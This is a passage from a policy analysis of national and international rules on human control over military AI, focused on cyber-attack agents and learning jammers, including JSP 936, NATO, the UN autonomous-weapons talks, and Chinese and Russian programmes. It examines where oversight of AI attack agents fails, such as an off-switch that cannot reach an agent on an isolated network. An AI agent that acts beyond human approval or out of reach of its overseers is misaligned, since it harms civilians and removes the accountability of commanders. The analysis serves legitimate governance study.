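- Project teams must assess the ethical risks at the outset, and again if a change to the project alters them.
- For each intended use, they must set out where people exercise control and who is accountable.
- They must define the conditions in which the AI is meant to work and put measures in place to keep its behaviour within bounds, such as limits on area, time or function.
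- Testers must show that the AI behaves safely when it meets something outside those conditions.
- If a system in service goes beyond acceptable bounds, the forces must stop using it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

The risk rating determines who has to approve the project.

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
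| Major | A department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible for the project, which may delegate the decision |

Teams rate the risk that remains once safeguards are in place "and working as intended". This method is common, but it could understate the risk of a cyber agent. If the main safeguard is an operator who can switch the agent off, a team might rate the risk as moderate and keep the decision within its own organisation. But the switch would not work on a network with no outside connection, so the rating would be too low there.

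Each large defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send an annual statement of assurance to the second permanent secretary. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations with such an officer. These officers make sure their organisations have procedures, training and ways to report problems upwards. They don't test or certify systems, or take charge of their use in operations.

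The same report describes the ministry's work on responsible AI as "at a formative stage", with a shortage of qualified people as the biggest difficulty. Staff were still turning general policy into guidance for particular uses. This fits the cover note to JSP 936, which calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to do so. Teams can also adapt requirements that a given system can't meet, if they assess and manage the added risk.

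The ministry did not disclose in the report how many projects it rated severe or whether it halted any, so there is little evidence of how far the rules restrain developers. The toolkit for assessing ethical risk is not public either, according to *Supporting Resources* from Dstl, the ministry's science laboratory.

### How far JSP 936 reaches cyber-attack and jamming

JSP 936 does not mention offensive cyber operations or electronic warfare, but it does not exempt them. An attack agent that runs on a language model and a jammer that learns are both clearly AI under the ministry's description, so the rules apply whether or not British officials consider them weapons. Britain therefore avoids the gap that Directive 3000.09 leaves in the United States.

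Britain's rule probably doesn't cover scripts. The ministry contrasts autonomous systems with automated ones that "only perform pre-programmed actions", and a worm like Stuxnet looks closer to the second kind. The rule might therefore not cover a simple program that could do as much damage as an AI agent.

For learning jammers, JSP 936 is more specific than the American directive. Under JSP 936, teams that expect an AI system to change in use should plan how to control those changes, and testers must check both the old and new behaviour of an updated system. These requirements would apply to StormShroud's jammer if the RAF let it learn in flight. Like the American testing rules, they do not explain how to test a jammer that changes between transmissions.

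Attack agents do not fit neatly into the ministry's two categories of AI system. Robotic and autonomous systems are physical platforms that typically move. Digital systems take in data and give information to a person or another machine, and the ministry's main worry about them is that a plausible but wrong output will mislead someone. A cyber agent has no body, but like a robot it acts on its surroundings, observes the result and acts again. The ministry accepts that the line between the categories is blurred, but a team that treated an attack agent as an ordinary digital system might still focus too much on misleading outputs and too little on the damage the agent could do.

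Under existing ministry policy, the uses of AI that "merit special attention" are kinetic effects and "novel and contentious applications". Jammers and most attack software have no kinetic effect. The first British attack agent would surely count as novel, but a later, more capable one might not.

The larger weakness is that JSP 936 sets no minimum level of human control. If Britain built something like ECHOTRIBBLE, the US Army's planned attack software, its developers would have to explain where people controlled it. They could answer that soldiers had chosen its triggers and limits before releasing it, and the project could go ahead if senior officials accepted the remaining risk. This process is still a useful check, because named people would have to record the argument and approve it.

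### The National Cyber Force

JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff, but GCHQ, the ministry's partner in the National Cyber Force, is a separate agency. The ministry's Cyber and Electromagnetic Command belongs to the larger Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, which has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. If GCHQ built an attack agent, the ministry would have to hold it to the same standard when acquiring it for the forces. It is less clear which rules would apply if GCHQ staff in the joint force used it.

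In *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), the National Cyber Force set out its own principles, committing to be accountable, precise and calibrated. Accountability includes ministerial approval and oversight by judges and Parliament. Precision concerns an operation's timing and targeting, and calibration means assessing and controlling its effects.

These principles apply to every operation, whatever tool it uses, so they cover scripts that JSP 936 may not cover. But they are a public statement of how the force works and have no legal effect of their own, and they set no limit on what AI may do alone. The force would find it hard to call an agent precise and calibrated if nobody could predict its route to the target, and might have to restrict the agent to a few networks that staff had already mapped.

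### NATO's principles and borrowed cyber-attacks

NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021 and kept them when they revised the alliance's AI strategy in July 2024. Under the principle most relevant to human control, members must develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army professional discussion site. Another principle calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

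NATO's AI principles are political commitments that each government carries out in its own way. They cover AI in general, including cyber agents and learning jammers. Britain's defence ministry describes its own principles as closely aligned with them. In 2024 it reported that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which could eventually give the principles more practical effect.

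The Cove calls the American, British and NATO standards "siblings" because all three rest on the same law of war, but they differ in what a person has to judge. The American standard concerns judgement over the use of force, while NATO's concerns care in developing and using AI. A government could meet NATO's standard by testing an agent thoroughly and naming someone responsible for it, even if no one approved the individual attacks.

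NATO has no offensive cyber force of its own. Since 2018, members have been able to offer what the alliance calls "sovereign cyber effects provided voluntarily by allies". A NATO commander might ask members to disable an enemy radar network for an hour, and a member that agreed would do it with its own people and software under its own law. It would keep control of the operation and would not have to reveal how its tool worked.

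This splits the decisions about a cyber-attack between two authorities. The NATO commander chooses the effect, while the member state chooses the tool, releases it and controls any change of method. The commander may not know whether the tool is an AI agent, let alone how much freedom it has. Each country has good reason to keep its attack tools secret, because they may stop working once others learn about them. But this secrecy also prevents NATO from checking whether the member is following the principles it signed up to.

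An article in The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to decide on a strike recommended by an ally's AI, and who has to ask a legal adviser whose standard applies. The answer is clearer in a cyber operation for NATO, because the country that carries out the attack applies its own rules, but the officer who requested the attack has less basis for judging it.

### Israel

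Israel appears to have no public equivalent of JSP 936 or Directive 3000.09. Its best-known official statement concerns Lavender, a system that helped produce lists of people to target in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army relied heavily on such lists.

According to The Cove, the Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". That amounts to an assurance that people stay in the loop, but the approvals reportedly took about 20 seconds. The military disputes the reporting. Its statement describes how it uses particular systems without setting a standard for others, and it doesn't mention cyber-attack or jamming.

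### The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts ended three years of work in 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, notes that the group's task was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The group could therefore prepare text for an agreement without deciding whether the agreement would bind states. In March, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that the text under discussion was non-binding.

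The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that, once in use, can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The draft sets a standard of context-appropriate human judgement and control, which resembles the British one. The experts had agreed on the wording only provisionally, and no part would be final until they had agreed on all of it.

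In September the group adopted a final report much weaker than many states wanted, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). A conference of the treaty's members, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what to do next.

Support for negotiations had grown by then. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 states ready to begin. A group of 50 states, led by Ireland and including France and Germany, proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 to produce a draft protocol, according to The Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Britain did not back the proposal. Russia, the United States and Israel were among the states that opposed a timetable for a binding agreement.

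The conference decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Løvold, who works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, reconstructed the final night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

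States now have until 2028 to work on a possible agreement, with no commitment that it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The outcome usefully keeps all the major military powers in the talks, but it does not require any armed force to change how it builds or uses a weapon.

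### What the word "lethal" might leave out

Even a binding treaty might not have covered cyber-attack or jamming. Delegates have argued for a decade over whether the talks should cover all autonomous weapons or only lethal ones. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, lists China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among those that want to keep the word "lethal". France wanted a broad description of the weapons. Several delegations pointed out that describing a weapon in the text would not automatically ban it.

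In 2026 the chair presented delegates with a revised draft that no longer defined "lethal", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Removing the definition may have helped the talks progress, but it left the scope of the text uncertain.

If "lethal" means designed to kill, the draft excludes nearly all jammers and most attack software. If it means able to cause death, the draft could cover many more, such as an agent that cuts the power to a hospital or a jammer that blocks an aircraft's navigation. Even then, the draft would apply only to systems that include a weapon, and governments could argue that a jammer or a piece of code isn't one.

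Even if it dropped the word "lethal", a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons might cover an attack agent during a war but not before it. The convention applies to armed conflict, whereas states often carry out cyber operations against countries they are not at war with.

### The Red Cross and the case against a treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It wants states to ban those whose effects people can't adequately predict and those that target people. For the rest, it proposes limits on the kind of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, along with human supervision and the ability to step in and switch the weapon off.

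The limits on time and area would suit a learning jammer. The ban on unpredictable weapons would be a much greater obstacle for an agent that runs on a language model. But the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, and states disagree about when a cyber operation counts as force.

Existing law may impose further requirements. The Red Cross considers that disabling a computer during an armed conflict can be an attack under the law of war, even without physical damage. On that view, a commander who releases a cyber agent already has to distinguish between military and civilian systems and take precautions to protect civilians. Some governments set a higher threshold, requiring physical damage or injury.

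The United States generally prefers each state to impose its own controls in line with the law of war, according to Bot Mutiny. This position has some merit, because the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, including future ones. However, the law does not specify when a person must approve an attack or be able to stop one. Leaving that to each government produces the existing differences between the American and British rules.

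Britain raised a more practical objection in its 2022 policy, warning that states would struggle to agree on definitions of autonomy and that advances in technology could make a rule redundant or easy to get round. It preferred to develop norms and good practice. The long dispute over "lethal" suggests that the warning was justified. But Britain's own JSP 936 uses a description of AI that the ministry calls "deliberately vague and incomplete". Negotiators could likewise set duties for the people who build and use these systems without first defining autonomy exactly.

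### Declarations on military AI

Some non-binding texts already cover AI beyond lethal weapons. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers "military AI capabilities" in general, and therefore cyber agents and jammers. Governments that endorse it commit to having their personnel use appropriate care and senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences. They should also have safeguards, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration has no procedure for checking whether governments apply these commitments to specific programmes.

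Nearly 60 states, including Britain, had endorsed the US declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The United States' more recent behaviour at the REAIM summits, a separate series of meetings on responsible AI in the military domain, raises doubts about how strongly it still supports the declaration.

The first summit on military AI, in The Hague in 2023, produced a general call to action that both the United States and China supported. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries backed a more detailed "blueprint" that provided for appropriate human involvement, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. Countries have grown less willing to sign as the texts have become more specific, although none of the texts was binding.

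In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution devoted to military AI. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI systems at every stage from design to use. It also asked governments for their views on uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons, so they could discuss cyber-attack and jamming. The resolution is a recommendation and sets no standard for human control.

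### UN talks on conduct in cyberspace

A separate UN process covers state behaviour in cyberspace, based on 11 voluntary norms that government experts agreed in 2015. A working group open to all UN members finished its work in July 2025, and states agreed to replace it with a permanent forum. Participants have discussed AI mainly as something that could worsen cyber threats. They have said little about how much autonomy a state may give its own attack software, and none of the norms requires a person to approve an attack.

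Under one norm, states should not carry out cyber activity that breaches their legal obligations and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure". This would plainly apply if a military hacker deliberately shut down a water utility. If an AI agent shut one down on its way to another target, the government that released it could say that nobody had intended the damage.

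## What China and Russia are building and what they say about human control

China and Russia both take part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but neither appears to have published an equivalent of the American directive or Britain's JSP 936 for its own forces. Outsiders have to rely on procurement notices, journal articles, state media and the estimates of rival governments. These sources are better evidence of what the two countries want than of what their forces can already do.

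### "Intelligentised" warfare

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of more than 100 Chinese articles, describes three steps in modernising China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Mechanisation supplies modern weapons in large numbers. Informatisation connects them and collects their data. Intelligentisation uses AI to manage the data, speed up decisions and automate weapons.

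Chinese writers use the term "intelligent warfare" loosely. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* surveyed 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020 and found that most did not define it, though they described it as a new stage of war based on AI and autonomy. Bassler and Noon's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (2021) reports that the PLA had adopted neither a definition nor a formal plan by September 2021. Mayer's *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025) argues that China's National Defence University had already made intelligent warfare the dominant model of future war in a 2020 book on strategy. Such a book is good evidence of how Chinese strategists think, but it doesn't set rules for which decisions a unit may leave to a machine.

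Some Chinese officers want to leave a great deal to machines. Wang and colleagues quote two writers from an air defence brigade who imagine software that receives a list of targets, assigns weapons to them and ends by "autonomously closing the kill chain". Cyber-attack and jamming would be central to this kind of war. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes the PLA's doctrine as paralysing an opponent by striking its communications, sensors and command systems, with AI helping to find the weak points.

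The PLA also has its own motive for automating decisions, as it distrusts its officers' judgement. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to assess a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. Software that recommends decisions might make up for these weaknesses. But an officer whose superiors doubt their judgement is poorly placed to overrule it, so a formal requirement for human approval might provide little human control in such a unit.

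Other Chinese authors are more cautious. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that AI models cannot take responsibility for actions, so their users must understand the models' limits and armed forces must settle who is accountable. PLA writers also warn about false outputs and "information cocoons", in which commanders stop looking beyond what the AI shows them.

### The 2024 reorganisation

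In April 2024 China dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which had been the core of its information warfare forces since 2016. According to the Department of War's latest annual report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Cyberspace Force, the Aerospace Force and the new Information Support Force replaced it and now answer directly to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

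The Cyberspace Force is responsible for cyber operations, electronic warfare, technical reconnaissance, psychological operations and influence campaigns. The Information Support Force runs the PLA's own networks and communications. China has therefore put much of its cyber-attack and jamming under one commander, which goes further than Britain's new coordinating command. But the Cyberspace Force doesn't do all of China's jamming. The navy, for example, probably intends to fly J-15D electronic warfare aircraft from its newest carrier.

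A single command could make it easier to attack a radar through its antenna and its computer at the same time. The reorganisation is not evidence that either kind of attack has become more autonomous.

### Chinese work on learning jammers

Chinese and American engineers mean much the same thing by cognitive electronic warfare. In *Overview of cognitive electronic warfare*, Huang, Wang and Zhao define it by its equipment, which learns about the electromagnetic environment by interacting with it. Huang and Wang work at the National University of Defense Technology, one of the PLA's main research universities. The similarity to American usage is partly deliberate, since Chinese specialists watch closely for new American ideas, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Blinding the Enemy*.

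Much of the published research concerns models and simulations. *Modelling and Simulation of Cognitive Electronic Attack*, by Zhang, Si and Wang, models a learning attack as part of a larger battle and includes a way to estimate how well the jamming worked. Two of them were at the National Defence University and the third was at an electronic equipment test centre in Luoyang. By 2022, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, had been studied enough for Zhu, Zhu and colleagues to survey its use in radar jamming in *A Review on Reinforcement Learning Based Radar Jamming Decision-Making Technology*.

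Wang and colleagues found more recent papers on using AI to recognise jamming and to work out which mode an enemy radar is in. A learning jammer would need to identify the radar's mode before it could choose a response. They also found that Chinese researchers complain of having too little real-world data, which has also held back cognitive jammers in the US Air Force. China may find this problem harder to solve than the US does, because its forces have not fought a war for decades.

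Engineers at leading Chinese defence institutes argued that AI combined with the physics of radio waves could win a "new form of war", the South China Morning Post reported in May 2026. They were proposing ideas for the future and comparing them with equipment in use today.

Probasco and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington studied more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In some, the PLA sought tools to detect and interfere with satellite signals, a system to find and connect enemy transmissions, and a library of algorithms for jamming communications. From CSET's description, it is unclear whether a jammer would only pick algorithms from the library or also learn during a mission.

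China has capable jammers. The Department of War reports that China fields a range of ground-based ones and is probably developing others to block military communications satellites and radar-imaging satellites. In early 2024, Chinese scientists claimed they could monitor and analyse the entire electromagnetic spectrum in real time. That ability would help a learning jammer a great deal, but the claim doesn't show that China has built one.

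### Chinese work on AI-assisted network attack

The most suggestive document on cyber-attack is a March 2025 request from a military unit in Anhui Province for a cyber range, a practice network, that would work with DeepSeek and other Chinese language models. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, report that the required functions included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The unit called the project a support system for generating professional cybersecurity ability, which sounds like training. The range could be used to develop attack agents, or the AI could play the intruder while soldiers practise defence. The US Army is more explicit in its ECHOTRIBBLE notice, where it asks for software that would find and neutralise targets by itself.

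In the six months to October 2025, dozens of PLA procurement documents called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. The Pentagon says language models are useful for "coding tasks to assist cyber operations", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). That could mean helping a person write a program, which is far less than letting an agent choose its route through a network.

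Many of the cyber requests in CSET's collection were for routine defence, such as detecting intruders and finding backdoors. One was for an "active" defence platform that would lure intruders with decoys and trace them to their origin. Another was for AI to test encryption methods, probably including one that the Japanese government used until 2013. The PLA could use such a tool to strengthen its own encryption or to read old Japanese messages it had intercepted.

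Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that their collection contains no classified documents and that they couldn't tell whether any of the projects produced something that worked. Budgets were often small and deadlines often three to six months, which suggests that many of the projects were experiments. They also included some cyber requests that mentioned large-scale data collection but not AI, so their total may overstate the PLA's interest. But the most important attack tools would probably never appear in a public notice.

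Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from journals and state media. They found several reports of PLA units using AI to manage supplies. They found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up combat decisions or to make several AI agents work together, and no evidence of concrete use. A state television report from January 2026 comes closest to an exception. It showed researchers testing software that lets one person control more than 200 drones.

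There is much better evidence of China's hacking than of its military AI. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, Chinese state-sponsored hackers hid in American critical infrastructure. The Department of War estimates that China could at least disrupt something like a gas pipeline for days or weeks, which hackers can do without AI. The clearest case of AI carrying out most of an operation for a group linked to the Chinese state is still the 2025 espionage campaign, which used an American model and in which people approved the main stages. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, concludes that Chinese AI systems can already "contribute meaningfully" to offensive cyber operations, but it assessed the models Chinese companies make, and the PLA may or may not be using them that way.

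### China's five criteria

China's most detailed public statement on autonomous weapons is its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the UN talks. It sorts the weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The proposed ban covers weapons with all five characteristics below. China proposed the same five in 2018 as a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to *China's position on autonomous weapons*.

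| Characteristic | Could a cyber agent have it? | Could a learning jammer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality: a sufficient lethal payload and means | Hardly ever. Code carries no explosive, although cutting a hospital's power could kill patients | No. It transmits radio energy, although a crash might follow |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the whole task | Yes, on a network with no outside connection | Yes, on a drone that has lost contact |
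| No way to end the operation once it has started | Possibly, unless it has a stopping date or removes itself | Unlikely, because a crew can switch it off and a drone runs out of fuel |
| Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims whatever the conditions or targets | No, if it has even a rough description of its target | No. Wide-band jamming affects bystanders but does not itself kill or maim |
| Evolution: it learns and expands its functions beyond what people expected | Possibly, if a language model directs it | Possibly, if it composes new signals |

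A typical agent or jammer would fall outside the ban simply because it is not lethal. The hardest case is an agent that takes over an enemy's armed drone and fires its missiles, because the agent would then have lethal means it did not bring with it. But even that agent would escape the ban if told to attack only tanks, since it would not be killing regardless of the target.

The ban would also have little effect on armed drones, because it would cover only weapons that kill indiscriminately. Such a weapon would already break the law of war, and commanders would have little use for it because it might attack their own troops. Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) concludes that requiring all five characteristics at once would allow many of the autonomous weapons that China is developing.

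China's description of an acceptable weapon is much stricter. The weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must "always" be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it "at any time". If the PLA applied this to cyber weapons, it could not release an agent into a network where nobody could reach it. A jamming drone that lost contact with its operator would have to stop jamming unless people had another way to suspend it. The American directive is less strict here because it lets senior officials approve a weapon that nobody supervises.

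Two other parts of the paper weaken this standard. China wants the UN talks to concentrate on weapons with a lethal payload, so the standard may not apply to attack software or jammers. It also wants each country to decide which measures to apply to acceptable weapons and how to carry them out. Under the paper's definitions, China would not ban a lethal weapon that distinguishes between targets but that people can't suspend, although it would not count the weapon as acceptable either.

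China's diplomats and its military researchers also seem to worry about different things. The diplomats say one characteristic of an unacceptable weapon is that it develops beyond human expectations. Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors paid little attention to AI acting outside human control, or to the risk that it might escalate a conflict. PLA researchers may discuss these subjects in secret or in other journals, but there's little public sign that the diplomats' concern has influenced them.

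China has a legal duty to review new weapons because it has joined the same protocol to the Geneva Conventions that binds Britain. Mako notes that China reveals very little about its reviews, so outsiders don't know whether they include cyber weapons. China has made a firmer commitment on nuclear weapons, affirming that people must keep control of the decision to use them, according to the Department of War.

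### Bylina

Russia's best-known use of AI in electronic warfare is a command system called the RB-109A Bylina. According to UAS Vision's *Russian AI Drone-Killer Destroyed in Ukraine by a Drone*, Bylina's receivers, mounted on five trucks, detect and locate enemy radars and radios, and the system then directs separate jammers against them. A Russian report, www1.ru's *Видят даже спутники* (2023), says Bylina's AI finds and classifies targets, chooses how to suppress them and gives the jamming stations their orders.

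Russian and Ukrainian accounts agree that Bylina has reached the troops. The Russian defence ministry says it first tested the system in the Zapad exercise of 2017, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Armed Forces Test and Refine Electronic Warfare Capability*. The Russian report of October 2023 describes it as entering service. In January 2024, DroneXL's *A Battle of Drone Technology in the Ukrainian Skies* reported that a Ukrainian drone had destroyed one. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian Armed Forces destroy newest Russian electronic warfare system "Bylina" RB-109A* adds that Russia had planned to adopt Bylina in 2025 but did so earlier because it had lost a lot of electronic warfare equipment. That explanation comes from the Ukrainian side, so it needs some caution.

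The evidence for Bylina's performance is much weaker. Interfax's *Russian Armed Forces to be supplied with AI-based electronic warfare systems* repeats a newspaper report in which experts expected it to make electronic warfare 40 to 50 percent more efficient. The 2023 report describes effectiveness rising "many times over". UAS Vision's figure of 50 percent, which it credits to "one assessment", may come from the same newspaper. No public test supports any of these claims, and a video of burning trucks can't show how well the software worked.

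It is also unclear how much Bylina relies on AI. Interfax mentions only "elements of artificial intelligence", and conventional software could match a known radar to a suitable jammer. Such uncertainty is common in reports on Russian equipment. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia’s Military Boosts Electromagnetic Spectrum Capability* describes a newer jammer, Divnomorye-U, that automatically detects and analyses radar signals, and concludes that it "undoubtedly" uses AI. The analyst inferred this from the automation, which does not require AI.

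If the Russian description is right, Bylina can choose the target, choose the technique and order the jamming to start. These are three of the five decisions that a commander can assign to a person. It is unknown whether an officer has to confirm Bylina's orders. The crew of a jamming station could question an order, but they would have less information about the battlefield than Bylina does and might have only seconds to object.

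### Russia's wartime experience and its official position

Bylina fits a long-standing Russian interest in automating command. Chatham House (2021) found that Russia's military AI concentrated on disrupting an opponent's command and communications. Defense One's *Russia Is Accelerating Its Own Link-Everything Network* (2021) reported that the military's plans for "automated control systems" to link its forces on land, at sea, in space and in cyberspace were already well advanced.

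According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, Russia has applied AI selectively to battlefield problems during the war in Ukraine instead of trying to complete one grand system. The destruction of a Bylina suggests one reason to avoid relying on a central system. If five trucks direct the jamming for a large area, destroying them can leave all the jammers without coordination. Armed forces could respond by letting each jammer act more independently, which would move decisions even further from a commander.

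There is much less public evidence about AI in Russian cyber-attacks. Russia's hackers are experienced, but nothing comparable to the ECHOTRIBBLE notice or the Anhui request has become public.

In the UN talks, Russia accepts that human control over weapons matters but holds that each state should decide what form it takes. Its 2024 paper to the group of experts, which sets out its general approach, appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024). Russia's position would allow almost any arrangement, including one in which an officer switches Bylina on and leaves it to direct the jammers.

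Russia has also opposed new binding rules more consistently than China. In November 2025, 156 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a resolution calling for urgent work towards a binding agreement. Russia and the United States voted against it, and China abstained. China supports a treaty in principle, but only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states have agreed on definitions and scope. States have long argued about the word "lethal", so this condition could postpone a treaty indefinitely.

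### How American practice compares

The United States has the most developed public rules of the three, which name officials and require tests for autonomous weapons. China has stated a stricter principle, that people must always be able to suspend a weapon, but has published no procedure for applying it, and Russia has published even less.

The difference is much smaller for cyber weapons. The American directive exempts them, China's paper concentrates on lethal payloads, and Russia leaves the form of human control to each state. None of the three countries has publicly promised that a person will approve each attack by an AI agent. Each may have stricter secret rules.

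American openness can also make the United States look further ahead or less restrained than it is. Its armed forces have to ask Congress for money and often advertise their contracts, so outsiders know about ECHOTRIBBLE before a prototype exists. A similar Chinese or Russian project might stay hidden until a target found its software on their network.

### Do rivals' advances force armed forces to give up control?

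Supporters of more autonomy argue that a force cannot safely wait for human approval if its opponent does not. Wang and colleagues warn that the PLA could dictate the pace of a battle if it can find and strike targets before anyone can react. Chinese authors make the same argument about the United States. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology predict that a "hegemonic country" with autonomous weapons would be more willing to intervene abroad, and they warn of an arms race.

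The argument is strongest where machines act directly against each other, as when a jammer faces a radar that keeps changing its signal. It is weaker for offensive cyber operations. A military whose opponent has fast attack agents has good reason to automate the defence of its networks, but that doesn't justify letting its own agents attack without approval.

Wang and colleagues list deception and interference, as well as faster decisions, as ways to respond to a faster opponent. They point out that a military which relies on brittle AI gives its enemies new weaknesses to exploit, so a force that copies the PLA's automation could repeat its mistakes.

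Analysts on both sides also have little evidence about what their rivals are building. American analysts infer China's plans from procurement notices for experiments that may have failed. A Chinese analyst who read the ECHOTRIBBLE notice could just as easily conclude that the United States was about to release self-directing attack software, when the Army had only picked a bid. If each side mistakes the other's procurement plans for working weapons, both may give up human control to match weapons that neither has.

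Supporters of autonomy can fairly reply that secrecy can also hide an opponent's capabilities. A government that waits for proof may get it only when an attack succeeds, and AI agents have improved so quickly that last year's evidence is a poor guide. This is a good reason to build and test fast systems early, but a weaker reason to use them without human approval, which a commander could still require until there is better evidence of what the opponent can do.

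Talks might reduce some of this guesswork. Probasco and colleagues want the United States to discuss the responsible use of AI decision software with China, though they doubt the two countries would make binding commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that officials or independent experts from both countries could discuss the risks PLA authors have neglected, including AI that acts outside human control.

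## Control by approval before the operation

Armed forces mostly reconcile fast machines with human control by having a commander set the target, the effect and the limits in advance. The system then acts within those limits without further approval. Artillery worked this way long before AI, since gunners could not steer a shell after firing it. How much control this gives over an AI agent or a learning jammer depends on what the commander knows when approving the operation, and on whether the system stays within the limits afterwards.

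### Who may authorise a cyber operation

In 2012 President Barack Obama signed *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a top secret directive that has since been made public. It required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included loss of life, significant damage to property, retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to its foreign policy or economy. Spying needed the same approval if it carried such a risk.

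The head of the department proposing the operation judged how likely those consequences were. Whether a plan reached the president therefore depended on a forecast, which is harder to make for an agent that chooses its own route. The directive warned that even subtle operations could have effects far from the intended target. It told officials to make all reasonable efforts to identify the owners and locations of the targets and related infrastructure.

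The directive already let the defense secretary act against an imminent threat without waiting for the president, under procedures the president had approved beforehand. The action had to be defensive, non-lethal, unlikely to have significant consequences and no larger or longer than necessary. For military campaigns that the president had approved, departments would coordinate on "targets, geographic areas, levels of effect, and degrees of risk". A commander would need to decide much the same things before releasing an AI agent.

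President Trump rescinded the directive in 2018, after critics complained about its elaborate review process, according to CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations*. Its replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), is classified. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* quotes Paul Ney, the Pentagon's former top lawyer, as saying the memorandum allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations. The military used these powers in 2018 to disrupt internet access at a Russian troll farm.

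Congress did not see NSPM-13 for more than a year. MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy* reported that one member was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place" after reading it.

The State Department later fought for more say over these operations and mostly lost. In November 2022 a revised memorandum was awaiting President Biden's review. An official told CyberScoop that it would require the Pentagon to send the White House details of its plans well in advance, and would give other agencies a formal way to object. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported that the Trump administration planned to re-examine NSPM-13, but no outcome was publicly known by early December 2026.

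Moving approval from the president to the defense secretary does not necessarily weaken human control, because someone closer to the operation may understand it better. But the public accounts of these changes describe which official decides, not how much a machine may decide afterwards. Advance notice also works less well for AI agents, because a diplomat can't object to a route through a friendly country's servers if the agent hasn't chosen it yet.

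### From request to release

A cyber operation in support of troops may begin with a request from their unit. Pomerleau (2017), in *Army releases new cyber EW field manual*, reported that under the manual the unit did not need to know the target network's layout but should provide current information about the target. According to the manual, approval might take longer than for other weapons. The Army replaced that edition in 2021.

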